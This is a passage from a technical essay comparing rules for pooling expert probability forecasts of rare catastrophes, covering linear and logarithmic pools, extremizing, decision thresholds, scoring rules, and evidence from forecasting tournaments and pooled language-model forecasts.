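In the last two worlds in the table, the reports are chances of success for two separate attempts, and the question is whether at least one succeeds. With chances of 30% and 80%, the probability is 86% if the attempts are independent. Similarly, if one expert on a risk panel gives the risk of a biological catastrophe and another the risk of a cyber catastrophe, they have answered different questions, and averaging their answers would understate the total risk.

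The other five worlds involve conflicting evidence about a claim or chains of reasoning with shared premises, and they require still other formulas. Two of them have identical inputs and differ only in whether the opposing evidence refutes particular supporting items or arises independently. Using either world's formula in the other loses 0.09 to 0.10 bits.

A second test compared the decisions that the rules lead to. A system can pay a fixed cost to have a person review an answer, or release the answer and lose 1 if it is faulty. It should pay for a review whenever the probability of a fault is above the cost. At a cost of 0.5, the linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the multiplied odds all lead to the same decisions, because each exceeds 50% exactly when the two reports add up to more than 100%. At a cost of 0.2, the choice of rule matters. In the world with independent evidence, the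 avoidable expense was up to 0.182 per round with an averaging rule, compared with a minimum of 0.165. A test that scores only yes/no accuracy at 50% would miss this difference, and thresholds for catastrophic risk are far below 50%.

The simulations also show the limits of a single extremizing factor. For two sources, the best factor was 2 with independent evidence, 1 with identical evidence and 4 when each source reported half its justified log-odds. When each source had one shared and one private observation, even the best factor, 1.2, lost 0.044 bits per round because the right correction depended on what each source had seen in that round.

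These results cover only yes/no questions with two sources, and the simulated processes were known in advance. Tammet and colleagues do not study how to identify which process produced a real set of reports, which is the hard part for a panel on catastrophic risk.

### Ord's card example

Toby Ord gives an example in which all these formulas fail. Someone deals a Jack, a Queen and a King to three players, A, B and C, and the highest card wins. A and B look at their own cards, and each privately reports a 50% chance that C will win. A player holding the King would have reported 0%, so neither A nor B has it, and C is certain to win.

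The linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median all give 50%. Treating the two players' evidence as independent, with a prior of one third, gives 67%. This is still too low because their evidence is strongly dependent. If C didn't have the King, A or B would, so they couldn't both report 50%.

One reply is that most panels aren't like this. Neyman describes a condition called informational substitutes, developed by Chen and Waggoner, under which each new piece of information helps less the more you already have. The card game violates this condition, because learning A's card reduces the expected squared error of a forecast from 0.222 to 0.167, and then learning B's card reduces it to zero, three times as large a reduction. Information from experts who have read many of the same reports probably has diminishing returns. But information from a panel with one specialist on attackers' intentions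 and another on their abilities might not, because what each specialist knows could be of little use without the other's knowledge.

Diminishing returns alone don't guarantee that a formula works well. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) shows that, for any number k of experts, some cases meet the basic diminishing-returns condition, yet no formula can guarantee more than 1/k of the improvement that sharing all the evidence would bring. Picking an expert at random already achieves that much. The proof splits a secret among the experts so that a randomly chosen number of them must combine their information to learn anything.

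A stronger version of the condition does justify extremizing. Moving the linear pool away from the prior by a factor of 1.29 for two experts, 1.53 for five and about 1.73 for large panels gives the best guarantee for a simple extremized average. For the example panel, this gives 0.76% with a prior of 0.1% and 0.29% with a prior of 1%. The first result is well above the 0.3% threshold and the second is just below it, so this method also requires the panel to agree on a prior.

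### Two experts a hundredfold apart

The table applies these models to experts A and E, who gave 0.02% and 2%.

| Where the two answers came from | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| One of the two models is right, with equal chances | 1.01% |
| Both are the same log-odds plus random error | 0.20% |
| Independent evidence, shared prior of 0.02% | 2% |
| Independent evidence, shared prior of 0.2% | 0.20% |
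| Independent evidence, shared prior of 2% | 0.02% |

If the prior is 0.02%, A has learned nothing and E has strong evidence of danger, so we should use E's answer. If the prior is 2%, A is the one with strong evidence, so we should use A's. Asking both experts for their priors could therefore matter more than choosing a formula.

Signs that experts have rival models include answers that form clusters instead of a smooth spread, and experts who each trace their answer to one assumption that the others reject. For example, E might think that AI instructions can replace hands-on laboratory skill, while A thinks they cannot. A good test is to ask each expert what probability they would give if the other's assumption were true. If A then says 2% and E says 0.02%, they disagree only about the assumption, and the right calculation is a weighted average.

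If the answers are spread smoothly and the experts trace their differences to many small judgments about the same reports, random error better describes the spread, and the logarithmic pool or the median makes more sense. Asking the experts to estimate again some weeks later would help show how much of the spread is noise. Five answers are too few to show a pattern on their own, and the example panel's answers could fit either description.

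Sevilla recommends the arithmetic mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, which is sound if the list of models is complete. Sevilla also recommends the logarithmic pool for considered views, in which experts have already accounted for everything they know. This recommendation needs more support, because considered views can rest on separate evidence, and the logarithmic pool then stays too close to the prior.

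It is also hard to tell whether an answer is a considered view. If A thinks there is a 5% chance that E's model is right, A's own probability should be at least 5% of 2%, or 0.1%. A considered answer of 0.02% means that A thinks E's model has at most a 1% chance of being right. A may have good grounds for thinking so, or may have reported the output of one model without allowing for the chance that it is wrong.

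Even when experts report their genuine considered views, the result of logarithmic pooling depends on which probabilities the panel pools. Suppose A and E agree that the risk is 2% if AI can replace laboratory skill and 0.02% if it can't. A thinks there is a 1% chance that it can, and E thinks there is a 90% chance, so their considered views of the risk are 0.04% and 1.8%. Pooling these logarithmically gives 0.27%. If the panel instead pools the 1% and the 90% logarithmically and then calculates the risk, it gets 0.48%. Only the second result is above the 0.3% threshold, although both methods follow Sevilla's advice. Linear pooling gives 0.92% either way.

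## Should the rule depend on the decision the estimate feeds?

Toby Ord argues that the right rule depends on what the pooled probability is for and why the experts disagree. He thinks a panel should usually take the arithmetic mean if the result goes into an expected-value calculation. His examples make a good case for the arithmetic mean, but they rely more on an assumption about the experts than on the decision.

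### Ord's case for the arithmetic mean

Suppose someone can choose between a sure 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with some probability and otherwise nothing. The gamble is better if that probability is above 2%. One expert says 10% and another says 0.1%. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth about 25, while their logarithmic pool is about 1%, which makes it worth about 5.

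Ord thinks the arithmetic mean does better here, and he illustrates this by lowering the second estimate to 0.0000001%. The arithmetic mean barely moves, so the gamble is still worth about 25. The logarithmic pool falls to about 0.001%, so the gamble would be worth only about 5 even if the prize were 500,000. If the second expert answers exactly zero, the logarithmic pool makes the gamble worthless however large the prize. Ord argues that if one of two experts says 10% and the prize is that large, no estimate from the other should rule out the gamble. He reasons that each expert is equally likely to be right, and the gamble is worth 50 if the first is right, so it must be worth at least 25 on average.

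In a similar example from a commenter called Linch, three equally trusted sources put the chance that a particular problem will shut down an organization within ten years at 10%, 0.1% and 0.001%. The arithmetic mean is 3.4%, while the logarithmic pool and the median are both about 0.1%. A manager who saw only the 0.1% would probably not look into the problem, because organizations close for other reasons much more often than that. Linch thinks ignoring the problem would be too relaxed when one of the three sources gives it a 10% chance.

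*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that decisions in general depend on probabilities, not log-odds. If one expert's answer rises from 1% to 3%, the expected loss under that expert's view triples. If another expert's answer falls from 0.01% to 0.0000001%, the log-odds change much more, but the expected loss falls by only 0.01% of what is at stake.

### Averaging outcomes instead of probabilities

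Ord doesn't favor the arithmetic mean for every decision. Suppose two experts put the annual chance that an institution will fail at 10% and 0.1%, and the value of a decision depends on how long the institution lasts. If the annual chance is a constant p, the expected lifespan is 1/p years, so their estimates imply 10 and 1,000 years.

| Method | Annual chance of failure | Expected lifespan |
|---|---|---|
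| Arithmetic mean of the two chances | 5.05% | 20 years |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.04% | 96 years |
| Average of the two lifespans | 0.198% | 505 years |

Ord thinks the logarithmic pool works better here than the arithmetic mean, and that averaging the lifespans works better still. The 0.198% is the harmonic mean of the two chances, which is the number of experts divided by the sum of their values of 1/p. His general method is to calculate the outcome under each expert's probability and average the results. The value of a gamble is proportional to p, so for a gamble this method gives the arithmetic mean. It would give the logarithmic pool only if the value were proportional to the log-odds, which is true of few real decisions.

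A single set of beliefs can produce both the 5.05% and the 505 years, so the two figures don't show that the rule must change with the decision. If the two experts are equally likely to be right, the chance of failure in the first year is 5.05%. Each year the institution survives is evidence for the expert who said 0.1%, and after 50 years the chance of failure in the next year is only 0.15%. The average lifespan is long because the annual chance of failure falls over time.

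A panel should pool probabilities for the period the decision covers. Over ten years, the two experts' estimates imply a 65% and a 1% chance of failure, which average 33%. Averaging the annual probabilities first, and then applying the resulting 5.05% to every year, gives 40%.

### Sevilla's reply

Jaime Sevilla replies that the best estimate of an event's probability shouldn't change with its use. Ideally, the estimate is the probability of the event given everything the experts reported, which doesn't depend on the decision. Someone who wants to be cautious can treat the probability as if it were higher, but they should then do so however they arrived at the estimate.

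The lifespan example supports Sevilla on this point, but the argument doesn't favor logarithmic pooling. Sevilla uses the arithmetic mean for rival models, and thinks that Ord's and Linch's examples implicitly involve them. A commenter on *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (2021) asks how to combine extinction estimates that span many orders of magnitude because they come from different distributions fitted to the same data. The commenter prefers the median, but Sevilla leans towards the mean. Sevilla thinks a high mean shows that most of the worry comes from one possibility, a fat-tailed distribution, and that the priority is to rule it out.

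Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, show how much information it can take to build a forecast that serves every later decision. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of patient. One doctor gives the first two kinds a 30% chance of having a disease and the third kind 70%. Another gives the first kind 10% and the other two 60%. If both doctors are calibrated, the true rates must be 10%, 50% and 70%, and a hospital can use those figures for any treatment decision. To work them out, the hospital needs to know how common each kind of patient is and what each doctor says about each kind. It might learn this from years of records, which a panel on catastrophic risk doesn't have.

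Sevilla agrees that the spread of the answers matters when the panel could learn more. Suppose that, before choosing between the sure 10 and the gamble, someone could find out whether the 10% expert or the 0.1% expert is right. They would take the gamble, worth 50, if the 10% expert is right, and the sure 10 otherwise. That averages 30, compared with 25.25 for taking the gamble without finding out, so the information is worth up to 4.75. If both experts had said 5.05%, the pool would be the same, but finding out which expert was right would be worth nothing. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* therefore suggests publishing the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the answers and the number of forecasts alongside the pool.

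Ord likewise thinks that decision makers should ideally work from the whole set of estimates, because any single number loses information. By the end of their exchange, he and Sevilla disagree more about how often the experts on a panel hold rival models than about decisions.

### Do careful experts ever disagree this much?

In another of Ord's examples, two surveyors estimate the chance each night that a rented building will collapse. One says 50% and the other 0.00000000001%. Ord thinks nobody should sleep there tonight, even though the building's expected lifetime is trillions of nights.

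Nuño Sempere replies that calibrated experts would almost never differ by this much. When they do, either one of them knows something decisive, like someone who has already seen how a coin landed, or something has gone badly wrong. If the surveyor with the low figure were willing to bet heavily at those odds, Sempere would give that figure a lot of weight and use the logarithmic pool. Sempere grants that the arithmetic mean is safer when any expert might be catastrophically wrong.

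Ord answers that scientific experts often do report such figures. They model the situation, calculate a probability of one in a trillion and give that as their own probability, without allowing for mistakes in the model. If there is one chance in a thousand that the model is badly wrong, and the risk would then be 1%, the overall risk is at least one in 100,000, ten million times the calculated figure.

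This argument is strong for catastrophic risks, where estimates often come from models that nobody can test. But it is mainly a reason to correct the low figure, which a panel can do by asking the expert how likely the model is to be wrong. Another suggestion from the same discussion is to interview the specialists, give the transcripts to skilled forecasters, and pool the forecasters' probabilities instead.

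Careless high answers are the main danger for the arithmetic mean. In a counterexample from the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth, who is badly wrong, says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like an excellent buy. A reply uses the same numbers for the question of whether someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence, while the tenth is right because they looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

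### Deriving an action threshold from costs

Expected-value reasoning also shows where an action threshold could come from. Suppose that acting costs C and prevents a loss of L that would otherwise happen with probability p. Not acting has an expected cost of pL, so acting is cheaper on average when pL is greater than C, or

p > C/L

If withholding an AI model costs $300 million and would prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion, the threshold is 0.3%. If a cheaper safeguard would prevent only half of that loss, L in the formula is $50 billion. The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A company that counted only its own $10 billion share of the damage would set its threshold at 3%.

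If each expert in the example panel is equally likely to have the right model, the expected losses from releasing the AI model are $20 million, $50 million, $100 million, $500 million and $2 billion under the five views. They average $534 million, so the company should pay the $300 million. In general, if wᵢ is the chance that expert i is right,

expected loss = w₁p₁L + … + wₙpₙL = L × (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ)

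The expression in brackets is the linear pool. The expected loss would be $159 million under the logarithmic pool and $100 million under the median, so either would wrongly favor release.

Averaging the experts' own probabilities can fail because it assumes that exactly one expert is right. If the answers are instead evidence about a single underlying probability, the company should multiply L by the probability that all five answers support together. With random errors in log-odds, that probability was about 0.22%, so the expected loss is $220 million and release is cheaper. With independent evidence and a prior of 0.01%, it was 99%. Expected-value reasoning alone therefore doesn't justify using the arithmetic mean of the answers.

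### When every expert would make the same choice

Another argument for linear pooling is that it ensures a panel prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, treat this as a condition of rational aggregation and connect it to weighted averaging. Linear pooling meets it because an option's expected value under the pool is the weighted average of its expected values under the experts' views.

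When there are more than two outcomes, logarithmic pooling can give an estimate too low to justify acting even if every expert would act. In the earlier example, a biologist and a security researcher both put the total chance of a catastrophe at 10%, but logarithmic pooling over the two kinds of catastrophe gave 6.25%. If the threshold for acting were 8%, both experts would act, but the pooled estimate wouldn't justify it. This can't happen with a single yes/no event, because all three rules then give an answer between the lowest and highest estimates.

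Bommier, Fabre and colleagues (2022), in *Disagreement Aversion*, argue that a decision maker needn't always follow the experts, even when they agree. In their example, a project could return +10, 0 or −10. One expert is certain it will return 0, and the other thinks +10 and −10 are equally likely. Both expect an average return of 0, so both consider the project exactly as good as doing nothing. A cautious chief executive might still decline it because the experts agree for incompatible reasons.

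Their model lets the pool depend on the option. For each option, the decision maker pools the experts' probabilities of doing at least as well as each possible result, and can give more weight to whichever expert is more pessimistic about that result. Suppose the lower figure always gets three quarters of the weight. The experts put the chance of at least breaking even at 100% and 50%, which pool to 62.5%. They put the chance of a profit at 0% and 50%, which pool to 12.5%. These give the project an expected return of −2.5, so the executive declines it. With equal weights, the expected return would be 0.

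This rule depends on the decision by design. As a result, the same event can have different pooled probabilities when the executive judges different options, so the panel no longer has a single figure to publish. For a company with one yes/no event and one threshold, it is simpler to keep the best estimate and lower the threshold, for example from 0.3% to 0.1%. Outsiders can then see how much of the decision comes from caution and how much from the evidence.

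### Every scoring rule has a matching pool

Forecasters can also choose a pooling rule to suit the scoring rule that others will use to grade their probabilities once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under these definitions, lower scores are better.

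Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, match each proper scoring rule to a pooling method. For a yes/no event, they take the difference between the score an expert would get if the event happened and the score if it didn't. They average this difference across the experts, and the pooled forecast is the probability that gives the average difference. For the Brier score, the difference is (1−p)² − p², or 1 − 2p, so averaging it is the same as averaging the probabilities, which is linear pooling. For the log score, the difference is minus the log-odds, so averaging it is the same as averaging the log-odds, which is logarithmic pooling.

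If one expert says 10% and another says 50%, the linear pool is 30% and the logarithmic pool is 25%. The table compares both pools with picking one of the two experts at random.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't happen | Log, event happens | Log, event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random expert (average score) | 0.53 | 0.13 | 1.498 | 0.399 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.204 | 0.357 |
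| 25% | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 1.386 | 0.288 |

Under the Brier score, a forecast of 30% beats the experts' average score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens. Under the log score, a forecast of 25% beats it by 0.111 in either case. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the pool matching the scoring rule always has the same advantage in every outcome, and that no other forecast guarantees as much. Under a proper scoring rule, someone who believes the pooled probability expects a worse score from reporting anything else, so any other forecast must score worse than the pool in at least one outcome.

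They also describe this as a business in which a client pays a contractor by the scoring rule. The contractor asks several experts for forecasts and pays each a share by the same rule. The contractor gets the largest guaranteed profit by reporting the matching pool.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee compares the pool only with a randomly chosen expert, and it would hold even if all the experts were guessing. The guaranteed advantage is also very small for rare events. On the example panel, it is about 0.00006 for the linear pool under the Brier score and about 0.004 for the logarithmic pool under the log score.

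Matching a pool to a score doesn't show which pool is more accurate, even under that score. In the table, the logarithmic pool's 25% has a better Brier score than the linear pool's 30% whenever the event doesn't happen. Under both scores, the logarithmic pool does better on average if such events happen less than about 27.5% of the time, and the linear pool does better if they happen more often. Neyman expects logarithmic pooling to do better in practice whichever score is used.

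*Aggregating for accuracy* (2022) makes a related argument for linear pooling. It proves that every pool other than the arithmetic mean has a larger squared error than the experts' average squared error for some possible true values. The argument holds for quantities that could take any value, but not for a single yes/no event. With experts at 10% and 50%, a forecast of 35% has a Brier score of 0.4225 if the event happens and 0.1225 if it doesn't, so, like the mean, it beats the experts' average score in both cases.

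Neyman instead suggests choosing the pool by the same judgment used to choose the scoring rule. Forecasts of 1% and 0.01% are very different under the log score but nearly the same under the Brier score. The Brier score equals the total avoidable loss from using a forecast for many decisions whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so only 1% of those thresholds are below 1%. For the log score, the thresholds are spread evenly in log-odds, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 9% to 50%.

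That is a good reason to score forecasts of rare catastrophes with the log score, but a company with one threshold can't use it to choose a pooling rule. With a threshold of 0.3%, 40% of the example panel would favor withholding the AI model. Compared with following a randomly chosen panel member, always withholding does better if a catastrophe is coming and worse if it isn't, and the reverse is true of always releasing. The company therefore still has to judge how likely the catastrophe is.

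Recent work on worst cases compares rules with a more demanding standard, the ideal forecast of someone who knows how the experts' information arose and can combine it perfectly. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* considers two experts whose evidence is independent once the underlying situation is fixed. Adding their log-odds and multiplying the sum by 0.585 keeps the average squared gap from the ideal forecast to at most 0.0255, compared with up to 0.0625 for the arithmetic mean. No rule can guarantee less than 0.0234. If the experts' evidence can be related in any way, no rule has a better guarantee than always answering 50%. These limits are too loose to help with rare catastrophes, because a squared gap of 0.0255 corresponds to an error of 16 percentage points. For experts A and E, at 0.02% and 2%, the 0.585 rule gives 0.07%, about a third of their logarithmic pool, but answering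 10% instead would hardly affect the guarantee.

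## Which rule has produced better forecasts?

When people forecast ordinary events, logarithmic pooling has usually scored a little better than the median, and the median a little better than linear pooling. In a large 2026 test on language models, linear pooling did better instead, at least when the weights came from past results. Nearly all of this evidence concerns events much more likely than one in a thousand, so it gives little guidance on rare catastrophes.

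### Forecasting tournaments

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, pooled forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The logarithmic pool had a better Brier score than the linear pool or the median, and an extremized logarithmic pool did better still.

A forecaster who writes as Simon M later compared the rules on 847 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. Simon M scored each rule with equal weights and with Metaculus's weights, which favor recent forecasts. Lower scores are better.

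| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Log, equal weights | Brier, recency weights | Log, recency weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Linear | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Logarithmic, extremized by 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.430 | 0.115 | 0.386 |

With equal weights, the logarithmic pool's log score is 0.029 better than the linear pool's, which means it gave about 3% more probability, on a geometric average, to what actually happened. The three basic rules ranked in the same order on a more recent set of 330 questions.

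The weights made more difference than the choice of pooling formula. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the linear pool's log score by 0.046, enough to beat the equally weighted logarithmic pool. But recent forecasts can draw on recent news, so a panel whose members all answer on the same day would gain nothing from recency weights.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared the mean and the median of the first thirty forecasts for each tournament question. The median generally did better. It also tested pooling only the ten or twenty forecasts whose written explanations scored best on various measures of quality. This improved the mean more often than the median, probably because the median already limits the effect of bad forecasts.

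In 1978, David Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 trivia questions, and linear and logarithmic pooling performed about equally well. The participants' probabilities were all between 5% and 95%, where the two rules tend to agree. In simulations by Jaime Sevilla, the two rules' results typically differed by less than three percentage points when the individual answers were between 10% and 90%.

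The simple rules may also perform alike because they all improve forecasts in the same way. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) analyzed four years of geopolitical forecasts and separated three ways pooling can help: reducing random error, reducing bias and combining different people's information. They found that simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing random error, and on theoretical grounds they expect the same of the median, trimmed means and an average on a scale similar to log-odds. Prediction markets and more complex Bayesian methods helped in all three ways.

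### Expert panels

Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, tested many pooling methods on three collections of event probabilities. Most of the methods were linear pools with unequal weights. Because the experts had no track record on similar questions, the weights came from substitutes such as the quality of their reasoning, their prior knowledge and their willingness to change their minds. Most methods were very similar in accuracy, but the majority beat both the simple average and the median.

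This suggests that a panel without a track record can still gain a little from weighting its members. Hanea and colleagues also explain that track records are hard to get because measuring skill at estimating event probabilities takes far more test questions than measuring skill at estimating quantities, such as prices or volumes.

The pooling method can greatly affect accuracy when experts estimate quantities. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) reports results from 49 expert panels whose members gave a median and a 90% range for each quantity. Averaging the experts' medians produced a mean error of 1,472 times the true value. Combining their whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median reduced the error to 3.8 times the true value. Weighting the experts by their performance on test questions reduced it to 2.2 times.

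These figures show how inaccurate an arithmetic mean can be when one person's answer is thousands of times too high, but they exaggerate the difference in accuracy. An overestimate can have an unlimited percentage error, while an underestimate of a positive quantity can't be off by more than 100%. Answering zero every time would give a mean error of 1 (100%), better than any of the three methods. The results also aren't evidence against linear pooling of probabilities, since a combined distribution with equal weights is a linear pool.

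### Pooled language-model forecasts

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, asked whether two weaker language models can together match a stronger one. They used 70 models' forecasts from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, each containing models that had answered the same questions. This gave 1,121 pairs in which both models were weaker than the best in their group. For rules with fitted weights, they chose each pair's weights using about half of the questions and tested them on the rest.

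| Rule | Pairs that match or beat the best model | Pairs within 5% of its Brier score | Pairs whose pool is at least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fitted weights | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Log-odds, fitted weights | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% |
| Linear, equal weights | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% |
| Logarithmic, equal weights | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% |

The choice of formula made little difference with equal weights, but a large difference once the weights were fitted. Fitting the weights more than quadrupled the linear pool's success rate against the best model, but it helped the log-odds pool much less.

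The fitted rules differ slightly from the linear and logarithmic pools described so far because their weights don't have to sum to one. If two models both forecast 50% and each has a weight of 0.4, the fitted linear pool gives 40%. A fitted log-odds pool gives 50% whatever the weights, because the log-odds of 50% are zero. The linear version can therefore correct models that overestimate most events, while the log-odds version can only move forecasts towards or away from 50%. This could explain part of the linear pool's lead. Peng and colleagues found in a control experiment that recalibrating models individually doesn't generally account for the success of the pairs, but that doesn't explain why one fitted formula beat the other.

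Adding more models helped little. The fitted linear pool had at least one successful combination in 11 of the 16 groups with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five. Peng and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Igor Douven of fifteen language models, in which logistic regression and neural networks trained on past forecasts beat the classical pooling rules.

A pool's accuracy also depends on which models are in it. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions, always with linear pooling. The best combination used four models. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where 50% forecasts earn 0 and perfect ones earn 100, although Grok 4 was the third most accurate model alone. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered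 the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

This similarity makes language models a poor guide to human panels. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between different models' errors. Averaging three equally accurate models with that correlation reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. A human panel with more varied information has more to gain from pooling, and a different rule might work best for it.

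Language model forecasts illustrate how linear and logarithmic pools handle failed runs. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) runs a model five times on each question and records 50% if a run fails. If four runs give 95% and one fails, the linear pool is 86% and the logarithmic pool is about 91%. The relative difference is far larger for rare events. If four runs give 0.1% and one fails, the linear pool is 10% and the logarithmic pool is 0.4%.

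### Does logarithmic pooling win only because it is more extreme?

The logarithmic pool is usually further from 50% than the linear pool. If a crowd's average forecast is too cautious, any rule that gives more extreme answers will tend to score better, whether or not it handles disagreement well. Alex Mennen, who defends linear pooling in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, thinks this easily explains the logarithmic pool's forecasting record.

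Linear pools are likely to be too cautious. In *Combining probability forecasts*, Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated if at least two of them have nonzero weight.

A short calculation shows why. Let P₁ and P₂ be two experts' forecasts, Q their average, and Y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. E stands for the average over many questions. If a forecast P is calibrated, then E[YP] = E[P²]. Applying this to both experts gives

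E[YQ] = ½E[P₁²] + ½E[P₂²]

But squaring Q gives ½P₁² + ½P₂² − ¼(P₁−P₂)², so

E[YQ] − E[Q²] = ¼E[(P₁−P₂)²]

If Q were calibrated, the left side would be zero, but the right side is zero only if the experts always agree. Otherwise it is positive, so events tend to happen more often than the pool's high forecasts imply and less often than its low ones imply. The gap grows with the experts' disagreement, which fits the finding in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* that linear pools become more underconfident as a crowd becomes more diverse.

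The logarithmic pool doesn't fix this problem when the experts agree. In the earlier example, two experts both said 80% on independent evidence. The right answer was 94%, but the linear and logarithmic pools both give 80%. The logarithmic pool is more extreme than the linear pool only for some kinds of disagreement.

As with extremizing, the correction should move the pool away from the events' average frequency, not 50%. Suppose the events happen 0.1% of the time. The example panel's linear pool of 0.534% is above that average, so if the panel's members were calibrated, the correction would usually be upwards. Replacing the linear pool with the logarithmic pool of 0.159% would lower the forecast, which is the wrong direction.

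Sevilla tested Mennen's explanation by extremizing both pools on Metaculus questions. He tried factors from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.05 and compared the pools, each at its best factor. Their Brier scores were identical, but the logarithmic pool had the better log score. Its best factor was also lower, as one would expect if it was already more extreme.

This suggests that extremeness explains the logarithmic pool's advantage under the Brier score but not all of it under the log score, which is more sensitive to forecasts near 0% and 100%. Sevilla cautions that he chose the factors using the same questions he scored. That improves both pools' scores, though, and a single factor can't overfit hundreds of questions by much. A bigger limitation is that the test covers only one community.

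A rule can score well by offsetting a crowd's bias. On the same data, Simon M also tried the geometric mean of the probabilities without rescaling, which always gives a lower figure than the logarithmic pool unless everyone agrees. It did slightly better than the logarithmic pool, with a Brier score of 0.128, because Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that events would happen. When Sevilla reversed every question, so that "yes" became "no", this mean did much worse. In a later rerun on the original questions, it no longer beat the logarithmic pool.

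### Does a fitted extremizing factor last?

A factor chosen after the outcomes are known will improve almost any set of past forecasts, so it is more useful to test it on the next set. *Aggregating forecasts* reports that the best factor for the 2014 geopolitical study's data was between 1.161 and 3.921. For the example panel, the low end gives 0.057% and the high end about one in 93 billion.

On Metaculus questions, extremizing the logarithmic pool by a factor of 2.5 worsened its log score. Eric Neyman suggested a smaller factor, and when Sevilla tried 1.5 on recent questions, the extremized pool beat the other rules. Simon M was unconvinced because, by Metaculus's own measure, its forecasters had been 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% since then, so a factor that would have helped in the past might no longer be needed. He also argued that extremizing makes less sense when forecasters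 can see one another's answers.

Sevilla proposed choosing the factor that performed best on the last 100 resolved questions and using it on the next 100. He was about 70% confident that this would beat the plain logarithmic pool. Simon M tested the method on past questions and found that it did only marginally better than the logarithmic pool and the median over roughly the last 200. He offered to bet against Sevilla at 70% odds.

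Simon M's argument is stronger. A rolling factor may do little harm on a platform where questions resolve every week, but the evidence that it helps is weak. A panel on catastrophic risk doesn't have 100 recently resolved questions from which to choose a factor, and using one from Metaculus would assume that the panel's experts are underconfident in the same way as Metaculus forecasters.

### How many questions would a test on rare events need?

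For the example panel, linear pooling gives about 0.5% and logarithmic pooling about 0.16%. Testing which is closer to the truth would require many independent questions on which the rules gave these same two figures.

With 2,900 such questions, about 14 or 15 events should happen if the true rate is 0.5%, and about 5 if it is 0.16%. Treating nine or more events as evidence for the higher rate would then be wrong less than 5% of the time in either case. With many fewer questions, the likely counts overlap too much to distinguish the two rates reliably. Even if all 847 Metaculus questions had been about events this rare, the best cutoff, three or more events, would have been wrong about one time in five if the true rate was 0.5% and one time in six if it was 0.16%.

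The number of questions needed is roughly proportional to how rare the events are. Distinguishing 5% from 1.6%, which is the same ratio, would take fewer than 300 questions. Distinguishing the logarithmic pool's 0.16% from the median's 0.1% would take about 39,000, because those figures are both small and closer together.

Scoring the forecasts runs into the same problem. Under the log score, the 0.5% forecast scores 0.0034 worse than the 0.16% forecast each time nothing happens and 1.14 better each time an event does, so one event offsets about 334 non-events. If the true rate is around 0.3%, the two forecasts are about equally good and no number of questions will produce a clear winner. Under the Brier score, the correct forecast would lead by only about 0.00001 on average, too little to show in a table with three decimal places.

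The forecasting tournament on threats to humanity had only 38 resolved questions. A panel that forecast 50 independent risks of this size every year would need 58 years to reach 2,900.

Existing datasets also exclude very low probabilities. Metaculus limited forecasts to between 1% and 99%, so every pool in Simon M's comparison was at least 1%. Satopää and colleagues' 2022 analysis replaced answers of exactly 0% with 1%. Aitchison and colleagues raised every pooled forecast below 5% to 5%, which would make the example panel's three pools identical.

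These datasets can still include wide disagreements. In log-odds, the gap between 1% and 50% is almost the same as the gap between 0.02% and 2%, the lowest and highest answers on the example panel. But a rule that works well for the first disagreement may not work well for the second, because the base rate and the experts' typical errors could differ greatly.

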